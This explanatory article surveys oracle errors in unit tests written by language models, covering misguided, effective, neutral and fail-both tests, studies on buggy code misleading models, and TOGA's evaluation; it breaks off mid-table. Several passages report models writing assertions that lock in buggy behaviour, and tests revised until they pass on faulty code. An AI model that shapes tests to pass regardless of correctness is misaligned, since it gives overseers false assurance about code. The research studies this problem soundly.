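# Oracle errors in unit tests written by language models

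## What a test oracle is and how it can be wrong

A unit test is a short program that checks one small part of a larger program, usually a single function. It runs the function, called the *code under test*, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected result. The part of the test that decides whether the result is correct is called the *test oracle*. Large language models now write many unit tests, and some of their oracles are wrong. A wrong oracle can make a test pass when the code is faulty or fail when the code is correct.

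*Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Zhang, Fang et al., 2025), a review of 105 papers, divides a unit test into a prefix and an oracle. The prefix, or *test input*, consists of the values and set-up calls that bring the code under test into some state. The oracle is the assertion that follows, which makes the test fail if its condition is false. In the review's example, a Java test for a library of number ranges, the prefix is several lines that build a range from 2.0 down to −2.0 in steps of 1.0, excluding the end point, and turn it into a collection. The oracle is one line asserting that the collection equals the list 2.0, 1.0, 0.0, −1.0.

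That list has to come from somewhere other than the code if the test is meant to check whether the code is right. Ideally it comes from a specification, which *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) defines as "an explicit, auditable description" of intended behaviour, such as a documentation comment or a written requirement. A prompt like "write assertions for this method" is not a specification, because it doesn't describe what the method should do.

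For most real programs, nobody knows the correct outputs in advance, and working them out by hand is laborious. This is the *oracle problem*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to a 1978 paper by William Howden. It describes the oracle as the bottleneck of test automation, because researchers could already generate test inputs automatically, but those inputs are of little use without a way to judge the output. The paper sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by where the oracle came from. In 317 it came from a formal specification, and in 245 from some other artefact, such as documentation or an earlier version of the program. Another 76 relied on obvious signs of failure, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with cases where there is no automated oracle and a person has to judge the output.

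Language models can also draw oracles from their training, a source missing from the older classification. An assertion looks the same whether its expected value comes from a specification, the model's guess, or the current program's output. Testers call the last kind a regression oracle; it can detect later changes but not a bug already present. Mughal and Bilal therefore classify oracles by what would justify the verdict. In just over half of the 83 studies they reviewed, the oracle was not based on a specification.

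### The median example

Suppose a specification requires a function to return the median of a list of numbers, using the average of the two middle values when the length is even. A programmer overlooks the rule for even lengths.

```python
def median(xs):              # buggy
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

The expression in the last line gives the middle element of an odd-length list and the *upper* of the two middle elements of an even-length list. The function is therefore wrong only for even-length lists whose two middle values differ. Here is the corrected program.

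```python
def median(xs):              # corrected
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2
```

Running four tests against both versions gives four different outcomes. The test `median([3,1,2]) == 2` is neutral. It passes on both versions because the list has odd length. The test `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` fails on the buggy program, which returns 3, and passes on the corrected one. It is an *effective* test, the only one of the four that finds the bug. The test `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` passes on the buggy program and fails on the corrected one, and researchers call such a test *misguided*. The test `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` fails on both. The sorted list is 1, 3, 4, 7, 8, 10, so the right answer is 5.5, and the buggy program returns 7. A slip such as rounding 5.5 up would produce the 6.

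| | Passes on the corrected program | Fails on the corrected program |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes on the buggy program** | Neutral: `median([3,1,2]) == 2` | Misguided: `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` |
| **Fails on the buggy program** | Effective: `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2.5` | Fail-both: `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6` |

The right-hand column holds the *oracle errors*, assertions whose expected result contradicts the intended behaviour. The misguided test typically comes from a model that read the buggy code and assumed its behaviour was intended. The fail-both test typically comes from a model that worked from the specification and got the sum wrong. You can't be certain of either origin from the test alone, since a model can also arrive at 3 by misreading the specification.

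Both runs are needed to tell the cells apart. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, estimated how far buggy code misleads models by counting the tests that pass on it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, objected that most of the tests counted this way are neutral. They gave eleven models buggy methods from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects with a fixed version of each. Of the tests that passed on the buggy code, an average of 93.77% also passed on the fixed version, and the other 6.23% were misguided in the sense of the table. The objection seems right, because buggy programs behave correctly on most inputs, as the buggy `median` does on all odd-length lists, and a test that records correct behaviour is not evidence that the bug misled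 the model.

The effective test and the misguided test use the same input and differ only in the expected value. The effective test finds the bug, while the misguided test would fail if the bug were fixed. The neutral test has a correct oracle, but the two programs give the same output on its input. A test can also be neutral because its assertion is too loose. The input in `median([1,2,3,4]) > 1` reveals the bug, but both programs' outputs satisfy the assertion. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* (2023), an evaluation of an oracle-writing system named TOGA, found this tradeoff between correctness and fault detection in practice. TOGA's assertions that a result is not null were wrong least often, but such assertions have little power to detect faults.

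Assertions can also be too strict. The test `str(median([3,1,2])) == "2"` rejects a program that returns 2.0, although the specification does not rule that out. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system in which AI agents build training tasks from existing software, has an agent check every assertion for demands that the task statement does not support, such as exact wording or a particular order of results.

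### Soundness, completeness and partial oracles

Barr and colleagues formalise these failings. Let *D* be a test oracle, a function that maps an observed behaviour *a* to true (acceptable) or false; it need not be defined for every behaviour. Let *G* be the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. Then *D* is *sound* if *D(a)* ⇒ *G(a)*, meaning that every behaviour it accepts is correct, and *complete* if *G(a)* ⇒ *D(a)*, meaning that it accepts every correct behaviour.

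The assertion `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3` violates both conditions, because it accepts 3 and rejects 2.5. So does `median([7,1,4,10,3,8]) == 6`, which accepts 6 and rejects 5.5. As oracles, the two are wrong in the same way. The first is misguided and the second fails on both programs only because this buggy `median` returns 3 for the first list and does not return 6 for the second. If the bug instead rounded every average up to a whole number, the second assertion would pass and would also be misguided. The labels in the table therefore depend on both the test and the particular bug, whereas an oracle error depends only on the test and the specification.

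A tester who does not know the right answer can still catch some faults. One method is to check a *metamorphic relation*, a rule that links the results of two runs. For example, if every number in a list changes sign, the median should change sign too. The buggy function gives 3 for [1,2,3,4] and −2 for [−1,−2,−3,−4], which exposes the fault even if the tester does not know that the correct median of the first list is 2.5. Reordering the list should leave the median unchanged, but checking that relation would not expose this fault because the function sorts its input first. Another method, *differential testing*, runs two independent programs on the same input and treats any disagreement as suspicious. Here, the second program could be the median function in Python's standard library. An assertion with an exact expected value, by contrast, requires its writer to get that value right.

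### Reference solutions and two kinds of accuracy

To count oracle errors, a study needs a stand-in for the ground truth, usually a *reference solution*, which is a program that the researchers assume is correct and run the tests against. Zhao and colleagues treat the fixed Defects4J version as defining the intended behaviour, so any program with different observable output counts as buggy. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, treat the original implementation as correct and inject faults into it to create incorrect code. These assumptions are reasonable, but they can be wrong. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), which describes training a model on competitive programming problems, mentions problems whose official solution failed some of the official tests. In those cases, either the solution or the tests must be wrong, and the failure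 alone does not show which.

Huang and colleagues use a reference solution to measure accuracy at two levels. *Test-level accuracy* is the share of tests that the reference solution passes. If a model writes ten tests for a task and seven pass, the figure is 70%. *Suite-level accuracy* (they call it task-level) is the share of suites in which every test passes, so this suite counts as incorrect. The four median tests have a test-level accuracy of 50%, and as a suite they are incorrect.

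The gap between test-level and suite-level correctness widens quickly as suites grow. If each test were correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a suite of *n* tests would be free of errors with probability *pⁿ*. For *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 10, that is about 35%. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a model that misreads a specification will tend to repeat the mistake in several tests. This would leave more suites free of errors than the formula predicts, but most suites can still contain an error even when a high proportion of tests are correct.

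Both measures have two limitations. A test may fail on the reference solution for reasons other than a wrong expected value, for example because the specification forbids its input. Neither measure accounts for whether the tests can find bugs, so a suite containing only `median([3,1,2]) == 2` scores 100% at both levels.

### Why the matter has grown

A wrong expected value in a unit test used to be mainly a nuisance to the developer who had to track it down, but two developments have made it matter more.

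Language models now write both programs and their tests, often in the same session. *Coding agents* are models that carry out a development task step by step, running tools as they go. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of 6,582 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) made with an agent's help and 3,122 with no detectable agent involvement. Tests were part of 42.9% of the agent-supported requests and 40.0% of the others. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) counted commits, the smaller steps that make up a pull request, and found a wider gap. Of 48,563 agent commits, 23% added or modified test files, against 13% of other commits. The size of the gap evidently depends on the unit and the sample. According to *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that include tests has risen over time.

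Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a training method that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, the score for a program can be a *test-based reward*. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) describes the standard version, which assumes an ideal test suite and gives 1 to a program that returns the expected output on every test and 0 to any other. Often a model writes the suite. The agents in CodeMidas, for example, built 5,545 training tasks, each with its own hidden tests. Developers also use such tests to choose among programs, and *Code-A1* (2026) describes generating several candidates and keeping the one that passes the most. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, write that synthetic tests "inevitably harbor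 errors" and design their reward to tolerate some of them.

### Two opposite meanings of "false positive"

Papers on software testing and reinforcement learning use "false positive" for opposite errors. In software testing, a positive is a test failure, so a false positive is a test that fails on correct code. The TOGA evaluation uses the term this way when it reports that 47.5% of about 62,000 assertions were false positives, meaning that they failed on the original program. In reinforcement learning, a positive is a reward. *AceReason-Nemotron* uses "false positive" when incorrect code passes all the tests and "false negative" when faulty tests reject correct code. Ye and colleagues use the terms the same way. Under these definitions, the TOGA figure would mean that nearly half of the assertions let incorrect programs through, which the study did not measure.

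Zhao and colleagues use "false positive" more narrowly, for a test that fails on both the buggy and the fixed program, and they count a misguided test as a false negative. When the buggy `median` passes `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3`, they would call the result a false negative, while a paper on rewards would call it a false positive.

The terms *false pass* and *false failure* avoid the clash, and the following sections use them throughout, whatever the original papers say.

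| What happens | Testing papers | Reinforcement-learning papers | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests accept a wrong program | False negative | False positive | False pass |
| The tests reject a correct program | False positive | False negative | False failure |

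## Tests written with buggy code in view

Developers who ask a language model for tests usually give it the program to be tested, and often no other description of what the program should do. The model then has to take the expected outputs from the program, so they can contain the same bugs. This happens more now that an assistant may write a program from a short request and then write the tests for it. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) compares this workflow with writing tests from the request alone.

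### How a bug gets into an assertion

Suppose a model sees the buggy `median` without any description and picks the input [1,2,3,4]. It follows the code to work out the expected output. The list is already sorted and half its length is 2, so the code returns the element at index 2, which is 3. The model therefore writes `median([1,2,3,4]) == 3`. It has read the code correctly but wrongly assumed that the code does what it should.

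Zhao and colleagues describe a real case involving `StringUtils.equals`, a method in the Java library Commons Lang. The method should compare two pieces of text by their content, so the string "abc" should equal a `StringBuilder` (another Java type that holds text) containing "abc". The buggy version used the string's own `equals` method, which returns false for anything that is not a string. A model that saw this version wrote a test asserting that the string and the `StringBuilder` are not equal.

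Older test generators such as EvoSuite reach the same result by running the program and recording its output. A language model that writes a test without running the program has to predict the output from the code. It produces a misguided test only if three conditions hold. The input has to trigger the bug, since an input like [3,1,2] gives a neutral test. The model has to rely on the code rather than another cue, since a model that goes by the name `median` and works out 2.5 writes an effective test. It also has to follow the code accurately, because a mistake will usually produce a value that matches neither the buggy version nor the correct one. A model that is better at following code could therefore be easier to mislead.

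Besides the code, names can influence the oracles that models write. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models were up to 15.40% better at writing oracles when the tests had names chosen by developers than when they had EvoSuite's generic names.

### Correct and incorrect code in the prompt

Huang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison, using five open models, such as Llama 3 8B and Codestral 22B, and six closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and are now several generations old, so the exact rates are out of date, but the study's design is still useful.

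The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three collections of short programming problems with reference solutions. To get realistic incorrect programs, the researchers had the models attempt the problems, then picked one failed attempt at random for each problem and used it for every model. They excluded problems without a failed attempt, which removed the easiest ones and left 85, 213 and 172 tasks respectively. For each task the models wrote tests from five prompts: the description alone, the description with correct code, the description with incorrect code, correct code alone, and incorrect code alone. The table gives test-level accuracy for the four prompts that contained code, averaged over the models.

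| Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description and correct code | 80.4% | 75.4% | 66.0% |
| Description and incorrect code | 57.1% | 46.3% | 37.9% |
| Correct code alone | 64.1% | 67.5% | 55.3% |
| Incorrect code alone | 57.2% | 46.1% | 37.6% |

When the prompt included the description, replacing correct code with incorrect code lowered average accuracy from 73.9% to 47.1%, a drop of about 27 percentage points. The paper reports this as a 57% improvement for correct code, measured relative to the lower figure. Suite-level accuracy on HumanEval also fell, from 48.8% to 31.3%.

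When the code was wrong, adding a description of the task barely changed the share of correct tests (second and fourth rows), even though the description contained the information needed to reveal the error. Some of this similarity between the rows may be due to a mistake, because the entries for Llama 3 are identical to the last decimal under the two prompts on all three datasets. Without that model, the differences are still less than half a point. But the description did help the tests catch bugs. On HumanEval, they caught the incorrect program from the prompt in 75.0% of tasks with the description and 53.3% without it, and the gaps on MBPP and APPS were about as large. It isn't clear why the description helped with this without raising the share of correct tests.

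Miscalculations and invalid inputs also lower accuracy, so lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more inherited bugs. Huang and colleagues sorted GPT-4's incorrect tests on HumanEval by whether the input or the oracle was at fault. The oracle was at fault in 97.9% of them when the prompt held the description and incorrect code, but in only 51.4% when it held incorrect code alone. In the rest, the input was wrong. Without a description, a model has to infer from the code which inputs are valid, and faulty code is an unreliable source for that as well as for the correct outputs.

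The degree of incorrectness mattered a little. For GPT-4, the researchers chose incorrect programs that varied in their similarity to the correct one, as measured by CodeBLEU, a code similarity score. GPT-4's accuracy on HumanEval was 75.7% with the least similar programs and 78.1% with the most similar. This difference is in the expected direction but small compared with the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect code.

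Huang and colleagues also tested the models on real bugs, because short puzzles are not typical software. They took 493 tasks from BugsInPy, which collects bugs from Python projects, and 500 from SWE-bench, which draws on GitHub issues. On most of these tasks, the models wrote no correct tests from either version of the code. The researchers attribute this to the length of the prompts, which in BugsInPy averaged over 13,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They kept only the tasks that yielded correct tests from at least one version, 10 from BugsInPy and 31 from SWE-bench, or about 4% of the total.

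On these 41 tasks, suites written from the correct code detected 13.5% of bugs and suites written from the buggy code detected 7.1%, a 47% reduction that is the paper's headline result. That figure depends on the strict suite-level count. At test level, the rates were 35.3% and 31.0%, a reduction of about 12%. Each task also accounts for 2.4 percentage points of a model's score. Five of the eleven models detected the same number of bugs from both versions, and GPT-4-turbo and one Claude 3 model account for about four-fifths of the gap. The real-bug experiment therefore agrees with the larger comparison but is only weak additional evidence for it.

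### Misguided and effective tests on real bugs

Zhao and colleagues used a larger set of real bugs and counted more precisely. They took 318 methods from Defects4J, covering 233 defects in 17 Java projects. Each method had to exist in both the buggy and the fixed version, be callable from a test, and have at least one human-written test that failed because of the bug. The last condition excluded changes that affected only style or speed. The prompt contained the method and its surrounding code, such as the constructor, fields and other methods of its class. Eleven models, most of them from 2025, wrote one set of tests from the buggy version and another from the fixed version. The researchers ran two of the models both with and without reasoning (extended step-by-step working before the answer), for a total of thirteen configurations. They then ran every test on both versions.

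The average configuration wrote about 3,540 tests from the buggy code, or eleven per method, and a similar number from the fixed code.

| Shown to the model | Misguided tests | Effective tests |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy version | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed version | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Models given buggy code wrote about eight times as many misguided tests as models given fixed code, and roughly a third as many effective ones. The 0.46% rate of misguided tests with fixed code is a useful baseline. Those tests match a bug the model was never shown, so they must come from a misreading or miscalculation that happens to coincide with it.

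The fixed version is useful only for comparison, since a developer who had it would not need the tests to find the bug. The higher rate of effective tests with fixed code doesn't mean that models detect bugs well, because they copy the expected output from the program whether it is buggy or fixed, and the fixed program's output is correct.

When models were given buggy code instead of fixed code, the average configuration lost about 200 effective tests and gained about 121 misguided ones. If the bug only altered expected values, the two numbers should be close. The buggy code probably also affects which inputs the model chooses. The corrected `median` has a separate branch for odd lengths, which suggests testing both odd and even lists. The buggy version has no such branch, so a model may never try an even one. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Unit Test Generation* (2024) gives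 some support to this explanation. It examined defects that models' valid tests had missed and attributed 74.99% of them, on average, to tests that lacked the specific input needed to trigger the defect.

On average, 4.61% of the tests that reasoning models wrote from buggy code were misguided, against 2.94% for other models, and 2.54% were effective, against 3.51%. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning removes differences between developers. Turning on reasoning raised the misguided rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 3.22% to 3.92% and that of Claude 4 Sonnet from 3.55% to 4.14%. From fixed code, reasoning models wrote a slightly larger share of effective tests than the others. Both results fit the idea that reasoning helps a model work out what a program returns, whether or not the program is correct.

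Zhao and colleagues extend the point to general capability. Across their configurations, the number of misguided tests from buggy code correlated strongly with the number of effective tests from fixed code (*r* = 0.90). Raw counts exaggerate this relationship because the totals ranged from 2,500 to 4,857 tests, and a model that writes more tests tends to have more of both kinds. The correlation between the rates was weaker but still substantial (*r* = 0.72). Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found no strong relation between how well a model writes code and how easily incorrect code misleads it. They tested older models and measured the drop in accuracy, which includes errors unrelated to copying the bug, so the two results do not directly conflict.

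### The dispute over the measure

Huang and colleagues found that tests that pass on the incorrect program made up 34.8% of those written from incorrect code and 26.3% of those written from correct code, averaged over the three datasets. Zhao and colleagues objected that over 90% of such tests on Defects4J are neutral.

The objection is right about the measure, but it doesn't undo Huang and colleagues' conclusion. Their paper also gives the share of tests that pass on the correct program, and the two shares together allow a correction. Let *N*, *M* and *E* be the shares of neutral, misguided and effective tests. Tests that pass on the correct program are either neutral or effective, so their share is *N* + *E*. Those that pass on the incorrect program are either neutral or misguided, with a share of *N* + *M*. Subtracting the second from the first removes the neutral tests:

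(*N* + *E*) − (*N* + *M*) = *E* − *M*

For tests written from correct code alone, this gives 62.3% − 26.3%, a surplus of 36 percentage points of effective tests over misguided ones. For tests written from incorrect code alone, the surplus was only about 12 points. This assumes that both published averages cover the same tests and weight them the same way, which seems likely. The same subtraction on Zhao and colleagues' figures gives a surplus of about 8 points from fixed code and a deficit of just under 1 point from buggy code. The surplus was therefore smaller with buggy code in both studies, but the subtraction doesn't show whether *E* fell, *M* rose, or both.

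If *E* − *M* is 36 points, then *E* is at least 36%, so more than a third of the tests written from correct code would have caught the incorrect program, compared with 8.51% in Defects4J. The failed attempts in Huang and colleagues' set evidently went wrong on many ordinary inputs, whereas a bug that survived in a published Java library tends to appear only on unusual ones. Tests that pass on these failed attempts are therefore less likely to be neutral, and the figure of over 90% probably doesn't hold for short puzzles. No one appears to have counted the misguided tests in that set directly.

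### Why a few per cent can matter

The denominator of the 3.84% rate includes many tests that could not have been misguided. Of the tests written from buggy code, about 58% were neutral and 16% failed on both versions. Most of another fifth presumably did not compile, since 21.30% of the tests written from fixed code did not. Only about 242 of the average configuration's 3,540 tests gave different results on the two versions, and 57% of those passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. The corresponding share among tests written from fixed code was 5%.

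The results are similar when counted by method instead of by test. On average, 62 of the 318 methods (20%) received at least one misguided test, and 45 (14%) received at least one effective test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the numbers were 89 and 45. If misguided tests were spread at random, with eleven tests per method, about 35% of methods would have at least one. The actual share is lower because misguided tests are concentrated in fewer methods, as one would expect if a model that misjudges a method repeats the mistake in several tests.

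Even one misguided test can cause trouble. It passes on the buggy code, so the developer who adds it to the suite gets no warning. When someone later fixes the bug, the test fails, and they have to find out whether the fix or the test is wrong. An effective test fails immediately, which prompts someone to investigate.

The rate also depends heavily on how a tool directs its tests. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They made small artificial changes to the code in each request, such as inverting a condition, and kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some model-written test could catch. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 was given the old code and the faulty new code and wrote a test aimed at the lines the request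 had changed. Misguided tests, which the paper calls fault-enforcing, made up 16.9% of the total in SciPy, 8.4% in Qiskit and 16.9% in pandas, while effective tests made up 2.6%, 2.4% and 4.8% respectively.

The misguided rates are roughly two to four times the 3.84% on Defects4J, while the effective rates are close to the 2.98% there. The set-up probably explains part of this. The tests targeted changed code, so more of them probably reached the fault. The model could also revise each test for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty program, which pushes the expected output towards the program's behaviour. The researchers kept failing tests so that they could count the effective ones, all of which a tool that accepts only passing tests would have discarded. The ratio between the two kinds of test is more informative than either rate, because the faults were artificial and only one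 small model wrote the tests.

Many of the misguided tests in that study were wrong in fairly obvious ways. Between 37% and 57% of them, depending on the project, expected the program to raise an error. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call with default settings failed, and the model wrote a test asserting that the call should raise an error. At least one injected fault led to a misguided test in 92 of the 145 pull requests, but this is a worst-case count because each request received many faults. Charoosaei and colleagues also carried the faults and their tests forward through later versions of the projects, and 83% to 91% of the misguided tests still protected their faults at the end of the period studied.

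### Evidence from token probabilities

Running the tests shows what models write, but it doesn't show how strongly the code in the prompt favoured one test over another. Zhao and colleagues tried to measure this with a *sequence score*. A language model produces text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Given a test *T* made of tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, and a prompt containing code *C*, the score is the average log probability of the test's tokens:

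*S*(*T*, *C*) = (1/|*T*|) · Σᵢ log *P*(*t*ᵢ | *C*, *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Here |*T*| is the number of tokens, and dividing by it stops long tests from scoring lower because of their length. Scores are negative, and a score closer to zero means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The test stays the same and only the code in the prompt changes. If buggy code biases the model towards tests that match the code's behaviour, a misguided test should score higher with the buggy code in the prompt, and an effective test should score higher with the fixed code.

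Three open models did the scoring because companies that sell access to closed models do not usually provide the necessary probabilities. Each scored only tests written by other developers' models, so that it would not favour its own style.

| Scoring model | Misguided test, buggy code | Misguided test, fixed code | Effective test, buggy code | Effective test, fixed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −1.21 | −1.31 | −1.30 | −1.23 |
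| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | −1.59 | −1.75 | −1.75 | −1.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.29 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −2.42 |

The averages all moved in the predicted direction, and so did the results for each of the 33 pairings of a scoring model with a test-writing configuration. A change of 0.10 in log probability per token adds up to 5 over a 50-token test, which makes the whole test about 150 times as likely (taking natural logarithms).

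Only the code changes in this comparison, so it is good evidence that the code causes the shift, but it is weaker evidence of how. The score averages over the whole test, including the set-up and variable names, while the expected value may be only a token or two. The change in the 50-token example could come entirely from one token that rises from 0.5% to 74%, or from a slight rise in all of them. Most misguided tests also come from models that had the buggy code in view, and these tests may borrow wording or inputs from that code. They would then score higher alongside it even if the expected value contributed nothing. Scoring only the expected value, with the rest of the test held fixed, would separate these explanations.

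Zhao and colleagues describe the scores as evidence from inside the model, but the scores are output probabilities. They do not show whether the model took the buggy behaviour to be intended or noticed the problem and followed the code anyway. A warning that the code may be wrong could help if the model noticed the problem, but might do little if it took the behaviour to be intended.

### When models do not follow the code

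Models write some misguided tests even when they can't see the buggy code. When Zhao and colleagues removed the method's body without replacing it, 1.62% of the tests were still misguided. When they replaced the body with a written description, the rate was between 1.62% and the rate for buggy code. The misguided tests written with neither the body nor a description must have come from guesses, clues in the surrounding class, or what the models had learned in training.

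Training can also lead a model to assert the original program's behaviour instead of that of the buggy code in view. Haroon, Khan and Gulzar (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution*, made one-line changes to the behaviour of short Java and Python programs and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for tests that pass on the changed version. In one example, the change made a program that counts distinct strings skip the last of ten strings. GPT-5.2 saw only this version but still asserted that the answer was 10. Of the 119,163 tests that the models wrote for changed programs, 23,977 failed, and over 99% of the failing tests passed on the original program.

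Haroon and colleagues treat this as a weakness because they define the changed program as the new requirement. If the developer intended the original, the same tests are effective. The models seem to have expected a familiar program and overlooked the small change. The share of over 99% is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept only programs whose original version passed all of a model's tests. Remembering the original programs also can't be the whole explanation. A model that relied on memory would still have given the right answers after changes that left the behaviour intact, such as an empty `else` branch, but only 79% of new tests passed after such changes.

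Defects4J is a public dataset, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on its human-written tests. Training on those tests, or on the fixed version of a method, could help a model avoid writing tests that accept the buggy version. Models would not have this help with a company's private code, so the rate of misguided tests there could be higher than 3.84%, but none of these studies measured it.

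## Models that write the assertion for a given test input

A model that writes a whole test has to choose an input and work out the right answer for it, and buggy code can interfere with both. Some tools instead use a conventional generator such as EvoSuite to supply the input, and a model to supply only the oracle. Generators are good at finding inputs that reach most of a program. *TOGLL* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2024) cites an early attempt to use language models for this on large Java programs, which reached only 2% of statements, compared with over 90% for EvoSuite.

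Generators are much worse at writing oracles. *TOGA* (Dinella, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a stack whose `pop` method does nothing instead of removing the top item. EvoSuite generates a test that puts a number on the stack, calls `pop` and asserts that the stack is not empty, because that is how the buggy code behaves. Randoop, another generator, treats any run that does not crash as correct, so its test calls `pop` on an empty stack and passes, although the call should raise an exception. Dinella and colleagues wanted a model to replace these oracles with ones that reflect what the developer intended.

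### How TOGA chooses an assertion

Dinella and colleagues noticed that the assertions developers write follow a few patterns. They sorted 100 tests by hand and wrote a short grammar of common forms, which covered 82% of a large set of developer-written tests. Their system, TOGA, builds a short list of candidate assertions from the grammar and picks one, rather than writing assertions freely.

TOGA receives the test input, the method under test and any documentation for that method. It first predicts whether running the input should raise an exception, using a classifier that Dinella and colleagues made by fine-tuning CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on this task. If the classifier predicts an exception, TOGA wraps the input in code that fails the test unless one occurs.

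If the classifier predicts no exception, TOGA uses fixed rules to generate candidate assertions. It takes the variable to check from EvoSuite's assertion, and the variable's type determines which forms are possible. A boolean can be asserted true or false, while an object can be asserted null, not null or equal to something. For equality, the expected value comes from the most common constants in the training data or from the constants and variables in the test input. A second CodeBERT model then scores the candidates, and TOGA outputs the best one, or nothing if the model's confidence is too low.

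TOGA can choose expected values only from its list, which is a serious limit. For a Java version of the buggy `median` and the input [1,2,3,4], the list would include 1, 2, 3 and 4 from the input and common constants such as 0. The right answer, 2.5, would be on it only if it were one of the common constants. TOGA could therefore assert 3, which the buggy program returns, but probably not 2.5. The method suits tests whose expected value was an earlier input, such as pushing 10 onto a stack and checking that `pop` returns 10.

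Dinella and colleagues reported that TOGA was 96% accurate on held-out assertions that fitted the grammar and 69% accurate on all assertions. Combined with EvoSuite, TOGA found 57 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J, including 30 that no other tool in the comparison found.

### What exposed the 57 bugs

*Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* reproduced the 57 detections and traced the cause of each. TOGA's exception oracles accounted for 5 and its assertions for 14. In the other 38, the test input made the buggy program throw an unexpected exception. Java's test framework fails such a test automatically, so the input would have exposed the bug without TOGA.

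One of the 38 was a bug in the Java library JxPath. TOGA tried three times to write an oracle for the same input. Once it wrote an assertion that expected 0 where the fixed program gives 1, and the other two times it wrote nothing. The experiment still credited TOGA with finding the bug, because the input alone crashed the buggy version.

The researchers then ran TOGA on 223,557 EvoSuite inputs from stable releases of 25 other Java projects. They assumed that the code was correct and used EvoSuite's recorded results as the ground truth. Of these inputs, 202,475 needed an assertion. TOGA wrongly predicted an exception for 18.3% of them and wrote nothing for most of the rest. Only about one in six got a correct assertion. TOGA also missed 81% of the 21,082 inputs that should raise an exception.

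The share of wrong assertions, 47.5% overall, depended heavily on their form.

| Form of assertion | Number written | Failed on the original program |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to a value | 21,735 | 74% |
| True | 17,025 | 56% |
| False | 5,375 | 35% |
| Not null | 18,785 | 10% |

Of the wrong equality assertions, 93% had 0 or 1 as the expected value. TOGA was evidently guessing a common constant, since it has no step that computes an answer. According to earlier work cited in the paper, developers in industry lose trust in a testing tool when more than 10% of its alarms are false.

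### Three faulty settings in the evaluation

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Evaluation for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, re-examined the same Defects4J experiment and found three problems with its design.

TOGA's evaluation used test inputs generated from the fixed program, as Liu and colleagues note, quoting the TOGA paper. *Neural-Based Test Oracle Generation* reports that Dinella and colleagues ran EvoSuite on each fixed version for three minutes, ran the resulting tests on the buggy version and kept those that failed. TOGA therefore started from inputs already known to expose the bug.

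Even without that selection, the fixed program contains information about the bug. EvoSuite searches for inputs that reach every branch of the code, and a fix often adds a branch. The extra branch in the corrected `median`, for example, would lead EvoSuite to generate an even-length list. A developer looking for the bug has only the buggy version.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by generating inputs from each version, using ten runs to average out the randomness in EvoSuite. TOGA found an average of 104.2 bugs with inputs from the fixed programs and 64.4 with inputs from the buggy ones, so the unrealistic setting raised the count by 62%. Both numbers are higher than the original 57. Liu and colleagues attribute most of that difference to their hardware, which probably let EvoSuite find better inputs. They also fixed an error in the original scripts that discarded a whole class of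 tests if one of them did not compile.

The second problem was the measure of false alarms. Dinella and colleagues divided the number of fail-both tests by the number of fail-both and neutral tests together, which gave 25%. But developers don't inspect neutral tests, because those pass. They inspect failing tests and need to know how many of those point to a real bug. Liu and colleagues therefore used precision:

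precision = effective tests / (effective tests + fail-both tests)

With inputs from the buggy programs, TOGA produced about 111 effective tests and 29,099 fail-both tests, a precision of 0.38%. A developer would have to look at more than 260 failing tests to find one that reveals a bug.

Precision can be this low because few inputs reach a bug, but any input can cause a false alarm. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 inputs reach a bug, and that a model writes the correct oracle for all 10 but the wrong one for a quarter of the other 990. It would raise about 248 false alarms, and its precision would be only about 4%. Neither measure counts misguided tests, so a tool could write any number of them without changing its score.

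The third problem was the lack of a simple baseline. Liu and colleagues added one called NoException, which uses EvoSuite's inputs without assertions and fails a test only if the program throws an exception.

| Approach | Bugs found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
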